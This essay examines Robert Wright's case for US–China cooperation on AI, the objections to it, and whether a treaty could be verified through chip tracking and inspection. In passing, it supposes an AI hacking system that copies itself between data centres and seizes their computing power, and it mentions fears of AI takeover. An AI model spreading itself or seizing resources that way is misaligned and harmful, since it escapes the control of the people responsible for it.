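# Robert Wright on China and AI: the objections and his replies

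## What does Robert Wright argue about China and AI, and who disagrees?

Robert Wright is an American journalist who has written about technology, evolution and religion since the early 1980s, in magazines and books such as *The Moral Animal*, *Nonzero* and *Why Buddhism Is True*. He publishes the NonZero Newsletter and hosts a podcast of the same name. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States should stop treating artificial intelligence as a race against China and work with China on international rules for it. He makes this case throughout his latest book, *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning*, published in June 2026.

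Few people in Washington agree with Wright. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, began their discussion of China by noting that beating it is among the few goals both American parties share. Many people also conclude that the United States cannot regulate AI or slow it down, because China would then win. Wright calls this the "But China!" argument. In *But China!*, an episode of his podcast on Chinese affairs, Kaiser Kuo introduced it as the talking point that Wright thinks is most likely to mislead people. Those who make the argument are usually China hawks, who favour confronting and outcompeting China, while China doves favour accommodation and cooperation.

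### The argument

Wright makes his case in conversation and in short articles more than in formal steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the gravest dangers from AI cross borders, so a country cannot protect itself by regulating AI only at home.
2. Protection therefore takes binding rules between countries, and enough openness for each country to know that the others are keeping them.
3. Countries that are struggling with each other for supremacy in AI will not build such rules.
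4. The struggle also speeds up a technology that societies need time to absorb.

Wright therefore concludes that the United States would be safer if it gave up the struggle. His argument rests on American self-interest and doesn't require goodwill toward Beijing.

Wright supports the first premise with two standard examples. One is a pandemic caused by a virus engineered with an AI's help. Even if US regulation prevented anyone from building such a virus on American soil, Americans would still die from one that came from a laxer country. The other is a hacking system that copies itself between data centres, growing stronger as it takes over their computing power. Here he had in mind Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws caused alarm in the spring of 2026. He told Rozenshtein that neither disaster is as likely as mass disruption of jobs, but his argument requires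 only that they be possible and bad enough. This is the firmest part of his case, and even Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who doubts nearly everything about Wright's remedy, told him in a June 2026 interview that he had not exaggerated the threat.

The Goldsmith interview in *The God Test* also has Wright's best illustration of the second premise. Covid may have started with a leak from a Chinese laboratory, though the question remains unsettled. If it did, the United States knew too little about the laboratory's work to feel secure or to help prevent the accident. Wright thinks the natural lesson was that such work needs more international oversight, and he complains that Americans instead concluded "China bad." He expects AI to require even more openness than nuclear arms control did, including what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge of another country that comes from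 close and friendly contact with it.

Wright's argument depends most on the third premise, which he supports in three ways. First, as long as Americans see China as an existential threat, any company that dislikes a proposed rule can say the rule would let China win, and in the current climate the company will usually prevail. Second, a government that relies on fast progress to stay ahead is badly placed to manage the pace of that progress carefully, particularly when its rival is speeding up in response. Third, if both governments believe that the first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, will gain overwhelming power, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to strike first, perhaps with missiles, and both have nuclear weapons. Wright took this last point from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and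 Alexandr Wang. Goldsmith objected that the United States was unlikely to use such power to bring down the Chinese state, since a revolution in China would wreck the world economy. Wright answered that American intentions matter less than what the Chinese government fears they are.

The third premise, though, is too strong if stated without qualification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. Wright grants that two tense rivals can "walk and chew gum at the same time" and still strike some deals. He needs a weaker claim, that rivalry leaves room for a few narrow agreements but that these will not be enough for AI. That may well be right, but it depends heavily on how closely countries would have to watch each other.

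Wright's last premise is about speed. He expects AI to unsettle work, family life, friendship and national security at roughly the same time, so that even a society able to adapt will take "a big jolt." When AI companies protest that regulation would slow them down, he would like people to reply that slowing down is a good thing. He also told Goldsmith that disorder helps aspiring authoritarians more than anything else, that a race produces disorder faster, and that China will probably be better than the United States at keeping order during the race. A race meant to protect democracy could therefore damage it in the United States. The argument is speculative, and Wright admitted that he could be wrong about how destabilising AI will be.

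### From the *Washington Post* to *The God Test*

Wright's position has been stable since 2023, but its target has changed. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, a *Washington Post* essay addressed to foreign policy makers, Wright (2023) asked whether AI, "not Cold War II," should be the organising principle of what the United States does abroad. He wrote that readers did not have to accept stories about machines disposing of humanity, because waves of unemployment, better tools for hackers and new ways to stoke tribal conflict online were trouble enough. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, who had said his one hope was for the United States and China to see that they were in the same boat. Hinton's precedent was Soviet-American arms control. Wright thought AI would need more intrusive monitoring than that, as well as rules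 that governments keep revising, and that a cold war atmosphere would make both much harder.

In the version for his own subscribers, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), Wright compared the scale of the change he wanted to the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but he wanted a turn toward engagement. Two months later he praised an article in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who hoped that China and the United States could find areas of agreement on AI while remaining adversaries elsewhere. But he complained in the NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* that they had not followed their own logic. If the danger was as grave as they wrote, he argued, both countries ought to give their quarrels lower priority and seek a broad détente.

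In November 2024 Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir, and Meta opened its Llama models to military use. In the NonZero Newsletter, Wright traced Anthropic's decision to the outlook of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a coalition of democracies to win a commanding lead in AI over the autocracies. Amodei imagined that China would eventually accept the coalition's terms and "give up competing with democracies," but Wright pointed out that he never explained which kinds of competition China would have to give up. Wright also argued that an AI company seeking subsidised power plants or loose regulation does better if it can present its request as a way to counter China, so the whole industry has an interest in making Americans more afraid of China. He did not attribute Amodei's own views to that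 interest, and has called him sincere ever since.

In December 2025, just after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Wright published his best-known account of his opponents, *The China Chip Rorschach Test*, in the NonZero Newsletter. It sorted elite opinion on AI into four camps. Carefree accelerationists, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, want AI to advance as fast as possible and were happy to sell the chips. China-hawk accelerationists want the same speed but opposed the sale, because they think the wonderful future they expect depends on America getting there first. The AI safety community fears engineered pandemics or an AI takeover. By Wright's account, though, most of its influential members also worry about losing the race and support chip controls, the restrictions that the United States has placed since 2022 on China's access to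 advanced chips and the machines that make them. The remaining China hawks disagree about regulation but all believe America is in a race it must win.

This sketch comes from long observation, not a survey, and Wright called his own claim that none of these opinions make sense a slight exaggeration. His interesting disagreement is with the safety community, because its members already accept his first premise. He singled out Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and had attacked the chip sale for giving away America's lead. Mowshowitz sees no conflict between fearing AI and wanting American "economic, military and strategic supremacy." Wright thinks the two conflict because the dangers Mowshowitz fears call for international governance, and a struggle for supremacy makes that unlikely and war more likely.

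In the same article, Wright proposes a specific deal, which is rare in his writing on the subject. The United States would relax its chip restrictions to the extent that China helped to build a framework for cooperation on AI. He wants America to use its leverage while it lasts to help create a world in which it no longer needs that leverage.

His tone has sharpened since. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, the NonZero Newsletter's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* praised Amodei for standing up to the government but called his China strategy "completely bonkers." In June Wright went further, telling a *Fortune* editor that the framing of an existential race was a "suicidal ideology," according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*. He was also exasperated that Anthropic had just raised the need for global coordination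 as AI systems approached the point of improving themselves, but had offered no plan for that coordination.

*The God Test* adds mostly psychology. Wright argues that governments will not cooperate on the necessary scale until people get better at cognitive empathy, meaning understanding how another party sees a situation without necessarily sharing its feelings or agreeing with it. One obstacle is what psychologists call attribution error. People attribute an enemy's bad acts to character and its good acts to circumstance or pretence, and do the reverse for friends, so once they see a country as an enemy, it can do little to change their minds. Wright recommends mindfulness meditation as one way to weaken these habits, which surprised some readers of a book about AI and geopolitics.

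### What he does not claim

Wright does not want China to lead in AI. He told Rozenshtein that he wants the two countries to talk and reach a balance "so that neither of us is super dominant." He also called the Chinese government's behaviour in regional territorial disputes heavy-handed, and he would urge the Chinese, too, to see past their national perspective.

He also rejects world government and worries that if a single world authority turned totalitarian, no rival would be left to oppose it. He wants international governance to be as decentralised and democratic as possible, and some of it would need only China and the United States. He does not predict success. He has pointed to modest signs of movement in 2026, including a renewed dialogue on AI between Washington and Beijing, but he described these to Goldsmith as grounds for hope and denied being an optimist.

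In the Lawfare interview, Wright did not make clear how far the United States should slow down if China does not, which hawks will want to know. He welcomed domestic regulation that would slow American companies, and he also argued that national policy alone cannot keep a country safe.

### Who disagrees

Much of the disagreement with Wright comes from people who have never mentioned him, but Rozenshtein and Goldsmith have raised objections with him directly. Rozenshtein, whom Lawfare now lists as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, suggested to him that even extreme hawks would welcome cooperation and doubt only that institutions can secure it. Goldsmith was blunter, and when Wright remarked that Goldsmith might accuse him of being too optimistic for believing that human beings can become better, Goldsmith said he would. He thinks that international agreements of this kind take decades,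 that we don't have decades, and that nationalism is now making them harder to reach. He said that reading the book had left him more pessimistic than before.

Some of Wright's subscribers have pressed him harder on China than the professors did. One, commenting on the November 2024 article, asked what would stop an authoritarian state from signing a treaty and then working on AI in secret. Another replied to the article on Amodei that arms races are real and that sometimes it is true that "if you don't do it, they will." In April 2026, Wright discussed Mythos with Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI chips, in an episode of *Robert Wright's Nonzero Podcast* that had a chapter called "How scary is China, really?"

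Reviewers of *The God Test* mostly passed over China. Scialabba (2026), in *UnHerd*, was the warmest. He called Wright's newsletter "a lone, sane voice" for international cooperation, but noted that the case for nuclear disarmament had been just as obvious sixty years ago. The *New Republic*'s reviewer, a self-described sympathiser with global governance, doubted that AI would bring it about, because eighty years under the threat of nuclear war had made humanity neither wiser nor more cooperative. *Publishers Weekly* (2026) called the book "intriguing but unconvincing" and its solutions "overly simplistic."

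Two bloggers went into more detail. Finite Ape's *The God Test*, by a reader of Wright for some fifteen years, complained that "slow down and cooperate" was nearly all of the policy and that Wright never asked whether any of it could happen. The reviewer also argued that two countries that both give up nuclear weapons may be no worse off than before, because the weapons are of little use outside a conflict. AI, by contrast, is useful to its owners every day, so each side has a reason to keep improving it in private whatever it has signed. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) was the only one of the five reviews to engage with what Wright says about China. Wright fears that Anthropic might let tribal feeling about China into the training of its models. Bayesian Investor guessed that it does not, but thought Wright's warning about such feeling applied well to the company's advice to government.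 He too wanted more detail on policy.

None of these people accuses Wright of misjudging the Chinese Communist Party, and no prominent writer appears to have called him naive about it in print. The charge comes mostly from Wright himself, who anticipates it when he disputes the general case for racing China on AI. Amodei argues that autocracies must not reach superintelligence first. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that America must control the core infrastructure of the most advanced AI. Neither man was writing about Wright. Wright did criticise Mowshowitz by name, but Mowshowitz seems not to have replied. When *Fortune* ran Wright's remarks about Amodei, Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic had declined to comment.

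## Is he naive about the Chinese Communist Party?

The charge of naivety rests on the prediction that a one-party state which represses its own people and pressures its neighbours would use dominant AI to make its rule permanent at home and extend it abroad. Dario Amodei has argued this at length. He was not writing about Wright, but Wright tries to answer his version of the argument more often than any other.

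### Amodei's case against the autocracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei raised the possibility that authoritarian governments would use AI to repress their citizens in ways that nobody could reform or overthrow. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that dictators today are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people sometimes refuse cruel ones, and that machines would remove this limit. An AI that could break into most computer systems and interpret what it found could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Armed drones could follow every citizen around, and an AI companion that had known someone for years could change that person's opinions.

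Amodei also fears for other countries. He expects AI soon to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." If one state's military had this and its rivals had nothing comparable, he thinks the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he suggested that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because a powerful AI might find that side's submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He fears this could end in a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

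Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might bring this about. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large datacentres and AI companies, one of which he runs. He puts the Party first because China has the world's second-strongest AI industry, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state, which has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. He says he has no animus toward China and thinks its own people are the most likely victims.

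Amodei's argument depends very little on what the Party's leaders intend. He reasons from what they could do and what they have already done at home, so someone who thinks Beijing has no wish to run the world could still accept most of it. That is a problem for Wright, whose replies are largely about intentions. Wright would prefer that neither country dominate, but Amodei doubts that such a balance would last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a small lead could grow quickly. Even if it did last, he argues, each autocracy could repress its own population indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

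Amodei is less convincing about how a lead in AI would become world domination. Bauschard (2026) complained in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. The analogy of the humans and the mice fits a contest between a country with powerful AI and a country without it, but the United States and China both have strong AI industries. Amodei answers that AI that improves AI can turn a small lead into a huge one, and by September 2026 he was reporting that this process had begun across the industry. The size and duration of any resulting lead are still guesswork.

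### Does Beijing want to export its system?

Wright first replies that people in Washington assume, but seldom argue, that China wants to impose its form of government on the world. He told Rozenshtein that this fear motivates Amodei and many others in AI safety, who expect China to do so immediately if it gets superintelligence. Wright finds it "very unclear" that China has this goal. He said he understood the evidence people cite for it and would be happy to argue with them.

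He has gone looking for those arguments. In *Does America's "China Consensus" Make Sense?* (2025), he debated Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, on whether fears of Chinese global ambitions are overblown. His conversation with Lennart Heim, *Mythos and China* (2026), included a segment on imagining Chinese hegemony, and in November 2026 Wright released another debate on AI and China, with Jeremie Harris. Scholars also debate what China wants, and a Johns Hopkins conference in April 2026, carried on the Sinica Podcast as *The China Debate We're Not Having*, gave a whole panel to the question. So "unexamined" is too strong a word for the field, though it may be a fair description of the politicians.

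Wright's best scholarly support comes from David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, who published "What Does China Want?" in the journal *International Security* in 2025. They analysed about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches, and concluded that China's aims are limited, have changed little, and concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. They argue that China's leaders worry more about keeping their own regime stable than about changing other countries' regimes. Official rhetoric is useful evidence of what a government cares about now, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with more power than it has ever had.

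There is also evidence on the other side. In a 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Niva Yau studied Chinese government files on 795 training programmes for foreign officials and concluded that Beijing uses the programmes to promote its authoritarian way of combining politics and economics. Amodei points out that China also sells surveillance technology to other autocracies. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, who opened the Johns Hopkins conference, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that China was making the world safer for autocracy without trying to convert other countries to its own system, which offers a way to reconcile these findings.

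If Weiss is right, Wright is probably right too on the narrow point that Beijing has no programme for setting up copies of its own system abroad. But that is little comfort to people whose rulers use Chinese equipment to stay in power, and Beijing might want to do more than help friendly autocrats if it no longer had powerful rivals.

Wright also thinks the American belief is partly projection. He told Rozenshtein that Americans plainly think other countries should have their kind of government, and that the United States has invaded or sanctioned several to push them that way, so Americans suppose China must feel the same. Amodei's essays give Wright some support, since an official in Beijing who suspected Americans of wanting to export their system could find that ambition in them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt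 and degrade autocracies from the inside," and he considers the idea that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, read Amodei's 2024 essay as a strategy for bringing democracy to China peacefully, and approved of it.

Projection explains how someone came to hold a belief, but the belief may still be true. To show that the fear of China is mistaken, and not only that Americans hold it for bad reasons, Wright needs evidence about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, another reply to Amodei, suggests that foreigners who want to know whether a country threatens them should ask whether it is aggressive, since authoritarianism concerns how a country runs itself.

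### The view from Mars

Wright imagines an observer on Mars who has no loyalty to any country and has watched the last half-century of human history, and he asks which nation that observer would least want to see dominate AI. He imagines the observer noticing that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has averaged at least one such attack per president, even counting only those that were illegal under international law. Wright wants to show that premises which seem obvious in Washington are not obvious elsewhere. He does not conclude that China should dominate AI instead.

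The date is wrong, or at least holds only on a generous reading. China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 and withdrew the next month, but border fighting continued through much of the 1980s. In 1984 Chinese troops stormed heights on the Vietnamese side, around Vi Xuyen, and the two armies shelled each other there for years. If the 1984 attack counts as a military assault on another country, China's record of restraint begins several years later than Wright thinks.

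The other two incidents critics might raise are harder to classify. In March 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands and took control of the reef, which both countries claim. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan frontier. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four Chinese deaths. Galwan was neither an invasion in the ordinary sense nor a bombing. Johnson South Reef was a small battle for territory, and Wright's wording makes it easy to overlook.

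Even with the date corrected, the contrast is large. China has not fought a war since the 1980s. Over the same period the United States has attacked Panama, Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan, Libya, Syria, Venezuela and Iran, some of them more than once. A reader can think several of those wars were justified and still see why the Martian would hesitate.

A count of invasions also leaves out most of what China's neighbours complain about. Chinese coastguard ships have rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them in waters where, an international tribunal ruled in 2016, China had no historic rights. Since 2022 China's forces have repeatedly held large exercises around Taiwan, and Beijing refuses to rule out taking the island by force. The Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would not see an attack there as an attack on another country. China's record since 1979 is therefore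 a poor guide to whether it would go to war over Taiwan, the war that most worries American planners.

Wright concedes that this conduct is heavy-handed. But he was exasperated when Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, criticised Donald Trump for not raising it at his 2026 summit in Beijing. Wright told Rozenshtein that the United States had just invaded Venezuela, bombed Iran and blockaded Cuba, and that the Chinese would have laughed at a lecture about bumping Philippine boats. He is probably right about their reaction, but his point is about American credibility and doesn't give people in Manila or Taipei a reason to fear China less.

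A deeper problem is that China's past restraint may not tell us much about how it would act with overwhelming power. For nearly all of the period Wright has in mind, China was far weaker than the United States and had good reason to avoid a fight while it grew richer. As it has become stronger, it has built and armed artificial islands in the South China Sea and put more pressure on Taiwan. A hawk can reasonably conclude that China was biding its time, though a dove can reply that it was already strong enough to attack several of its smaller neighbours and did not. We can't tell from the record which of them is right, because China has never been in the position Amodei describes.

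The same doubt applies to the United States, though its past provides more evidence. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, which counts in its favour, although it had few bombs for much of that time. After 1991 it had no military equal and went to war often. Amodei ranks democracies second on his list of dangers. He says their safeguards are eroding in some places, and AI weapons need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that remain. If AI weakens the checks that are supposed to make American power safer than Chinese power, America's past conduct is also a doubtful guide.

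So the thought experiment supports Wright's actual position, that neither country should dominate, better than it supports confidence in Beijing. It also leaves out half of Amodei's complaint, because Wright's Martian looks only at how countries treat each other. If it looked at how they treat their own citizens, it would presumably notice that Americans, unlike Chinese people, can still vote their government out, a difference that a balance of power between the two states would not change.

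### Seeing it from Beijing

Wright's remaining reply is that framing the rivalry with China as democracies against autocracies becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. He made this argument in November 2024 to Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* Political scientists call the mechanism the security dilemma. One country arms itself or restricts trade for reasons it considers defensive, its rival sees preparations for an attack and responds in kind, and the first country takes that response as proof that its fear was justified. Wright proposes cognitive empathy as a way to interrupt this cycle.

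In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries, so that staying outside becomes less and less attractive. Ideally the whole world would join, and every member would keep authority over its own affairs. Failing that, the coalition would be in the best position to contain the regimes that remain committed to repression. Amodei presents this as defence. Labenz, discussing the 2024 version with Wright, described an offer that China couldn't refuse, and wondered whether its present government was meant to survive the deal. Even someone with no sympathy for the Party can see why its leaders might regard such a plan as a threat to their existence and work harder on AI because of it.

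Labenz had just come from a war game at a conference in Berkeley, in which players acted out a rapid advance in AI in 2027. The game included a war between the United States and China, even though its AIs were relatively benign. This illustrates Wright's concern that the rivalry could do the damage even without rogue AIs, though one game among enthusiasts proves very little about real governments.

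Distrust of American AI is easy to find in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu feared a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race," because other companies would carry on without him. Americans who want to stay ahead of China reason in much the same way. But Liu is one engineer who worries more about companies than about countries, so his post doesn't show what Xi Jinping thinks.

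Cognitive empathy is a limited reply to the hawks, because understanding how the Party sees the world does not necessarily mean finding it harmless. A careful observer might conclude that its leaders are frightened, ambitious, or both, and would then need a policy that works in each case. Wright tends to use cognitive empathy to identify fears that Americans have overlooked, and he says less about what to do if observers find ambitions.

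Wright can hold these views without excusing the Party. Labenz introduced their conversation by saying that neither of them was a fan of Xi or would want to live under Chinese censorship, and that both disapproved of many of China's policies at home and abroad. Wright has called the treatment of the Uyghurs horrible, but he opposes using sanctions to punish it because he thinks they give the United States no leverage and hurt the people they are meant to help.

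The worry about harm is serious. Since 2022 American law has presumed that anything made in Xinjiang involves forced labour and has barred it unless the importer can show otherwise, so some Uyghurs may lose ordinary jobs. But a country can justifiably refuse to buy the products of forced labour even if its refusal changes nothing in Beijing. It is also unclear whether friendlier relations would help the Uyghurs more than sanctions have. Wright's policy may well require Americans to put the danger from AI ahead of human rights in China, and his case would be stronger if he defended that choice openly.

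Amodei himself has meanwhile moved some way toward supporting talks with Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The last of his three steps is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible." He still wants to preserve the American lead. Distrust of the Party is a reason to insist on being able to check what China does, a condition Amodei attached to his own proposal. But if someone with his view of the Party thinks an agreement is worth attempting, distrust alone cannot be a reason to reject Wright's proposal.

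## Could an AI agreement with China be verified?

A government that distrusts Beijing can still sign a treaty with it if it can check whether Beijing is complying. Wright therefore needs an agreement that each side can verify. The people who have pressed him on this, most of whom are not hawks, would like him to be right but can't see how verification would work.

### Why AI is hard to police

In his conversation with Wright, Rozenshtein compared today's hawks with the nuclear theorists of the early Cold War, who didn't deny that it would be good if Washington and Moscow became friends and gave up their bombs, but thought it impossible. In game theory terms, two countries may both prefer joint restraint to a race, yet each will race if it suspects that the other might, because holding back alone is the worst outcome for either. Rozenshtein asked what institutions could make restraint last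 without letting one side exploit the other.

Nathan Labenz shares much of Wright's outlook, but in their 2024 interview for The Cognitive Revolution he said such institutions would be hard to build because neither country will switch off its data centres and nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is doing. Labenz imagined American and Chinese researchers working together on a Pacific island, with their own nuclear reactor and no internet connection, where neither country could seize the project without destroying it. Even then, he thought, each government would wonder whether the other was secretly developing AI at home. He also suspected that China knows far more about Western AI work than the West knows about China's.

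Finite Ape objects that AI benefits its owner even in peacetime, while nuclear weapons mostly don't. This objection is more about motive than about detecting violations. The reviewer was answering a passage in *The God Test* on how Kennedy and Khrushchev used cognitive empathy to get out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another complaint is that the book ignores feasibility. Wright has at least discussed elsewhere whether a global pause is possible, in *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast conversation with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

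People who were not writing about Wright have made similar points. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Both doubts are reasonable, but only the first is about verification, because even perfect monitoring would not persuade a country to pause while it was behind.

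### What the temptation to cheat does to a treaty

A small example, not Wright's, shows how much Finite Ape's point matters. Suppose a government would gain G by secretly breaking a treaty and lose L if caught, and the chance that the other side catches it is p. Cheating is worthwhile if G is greater than p × L, so the treaty deters cheating only if p is greater than G/L.

Suppose a country loses 100 points if it is caught cheating, whatever it hides. A few hidden warheads might be worth 10 points to a country at peace, so inspectors would need a better than 10 percent chance of finding them to deter cheating. A hidden AI programme that speeds up the country's science, industry and hacking might be worth 60 points, so they would need a better than 60 percent chance. If the programme were worth more than 100 points, even certain detection would not deter the country.

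The time needed to catch a cheat makes this worse. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of catching a cheat each year, their cumulative chance would pass 10 percent in the first year but would not pass 60 percent until the fifth. Wright and Amodei both expect AI to change a great deal in less time than that.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, the inequality suggests that a treaty can be made safer without better inspectors, by reducing the gain from cheating or increasing the loss from being caught. Wright touched on the first when Labenz asked him about a contest between countries to cure diseases. He suggested that they agree beforehand to share the benefits, whoever won. The closer relations he wants could help with the second, since a country with valuable trade and scientific ties has more to lose when its partner catches it cheating. This seems a better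 argument for détente than some that Wright gives. But it fails if the cheater expects its secret programme to make it so powerful that it no longer needs partners.

### Wright's replies

Wright concedes most of the technical point. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, his second interview with Labenz, he called nuclear arms control a "relatively easy case" compared with AI. But he argues that the difficulty depends on who is being monitored. He said in 2024 that most people would think the United States could reach an AI agreement with Britain, even though British data centres are as opaque as Chinese ones. If relations with China improved, each country might trust the other enough to admit inspectors to its data centres and regularly exchange credible data. He added that this kind of trust does not mean believing whatever the Chinese say.

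As a first step, Wright proposed that the two countries' leaders strike a bargain over Taiwan. China would promise not to invade the island or stage threatening military displays around it for the rest of the American president's term. The president would promise to send Taiwan no more weapons and to do everything possible to discourage visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as Speaker of the House in 2022. The United States would also stop lecturing China about human rights, and the two countries would work out rules for the disputed islands near the Philippines. With the danger of war reduced, they could discuss how to reassure each other about AI. Wright said that if China refused, the United States would at least have tried.

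Both sides could easily tell whether the other was keeping the bargain, a merit Wright doesn't mention, because invasions, naval exercises and arms deliveries are hard to hide. But the bargain would be hard on Taiwan, which would not be a party to it and could not quickly make up for years of missing weapons if China changed its mind. American law also commits the United States to making defensive arms available to Taiwan, so a president could delay sales more easily than end them.

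The dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan is also a discouraging precedent, because the two governments could see what the other was doing and still disagreed about whether the United States had kept its promise. In 1982 the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce the sales gradually, while China described peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China took this as a broken promise, but American officials have maintained that the promise always depended on China's conduct toward Taiwan.

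Wright's other reply is organic transparency. He told Labenz that when Chinese and American business people have drinks together, and scientists and performers travel between the two countries, each country learns more about the other. During the Cold War, the United States was fairly sure that Britain and France had no deeply anti-American project under way, partly because Americans were so involved with both countries. He offers this as a supplement to formal monitoring, and grants that economic engagement can do harm, especially if it comes too fast.

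The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. Israel was friendly to the United States in the 1960s and let American inspectors visit its Dimona reactor, yet it hid from them the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no inspection system, and then built an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. Western governments learned its true scale mostly from people, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. This supports Wright's view that human contact can reveal what satellites miss, but Pasechnik spoke up some fifteen years after the programme began.

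The Soviet case is also a better analogy for AI than nuclear arms are, because laboratories that make vaccines can make weapons, just as a data centre can serve both a hospital and a hacking unit.

### Is the argument circular?

Wright wants better relations with China before an AI agreement because inspections require some trust. A hawk will answer that the United States can't responsibly relax until inspections show that China is trustworthy. If an agreement requires trust that only an agreement can create, the two countries can't reach one.

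The Cold War suggests how rivals might verify an agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data while they were still rivals. They also started with less intrusive methods. The first big arms control agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites, which each side could use without the other's permission. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of its missile sites only in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations were warming.

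So the argument need not be circular if the early steps require very little trust. But this only partly helps Wright, because it suggests starting with whatever rivals can already check and letting relations improve along the way, whereas he usually wants the relationship to change first. His order is right only if outsiders can learn almost nothing about AI without permission.

### What monitors could see

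Outside observers can learn a lot about very large projects. The biggest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and their cooling equipment and electrical substations show up in satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research group, already uses such photographs to estimate the computing power of individual sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists remote sensing, energy monitoring and customs data among the methods that need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. At least for now, building the most advanced models takes a sizeable industrial complex, though Scialabba worried that a dangerous AI, unlike a bomb, could be built without one.

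A satellite would struggle to tell a smaller project from ordinary industry. By a rough calculation, ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 15 megawatts with their cooling, no more than a large factory uses. They could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, in about two months. Even at a huge site that everyone knows about, a photograph shows roughly how much computing is possible but not what it is for, which was Labenz's complaint.

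Verifying an AI agreement with China would require access to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model, while keeping today's safe applications available. It is designed for parties that do not trust each other. Monitors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking their use. Tracking is plausible because very few factories can make the best chips. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, match them to declared data centres, and investigate any that went missing.

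The hardest step is confirming what the declared chips are doing without exposing commercial or military secrets. Labenz mentioned proposals for whole fleets of chips to report whether they are training a new model or running a finished one, though he thought the idea still needed serious engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND Corporation report by Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim (the chip specialist with whom Wright discussed Mythos) and colleagues, concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. The report warned that much of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

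This work suggests that it is wrong to say flatly that AI agreements can't be verified. It also unexpectedly supports Wright, since half of the RAND approaches depend on people being willing to talk, and people talk more freely when their country is on decent terms with the inspectors' country.

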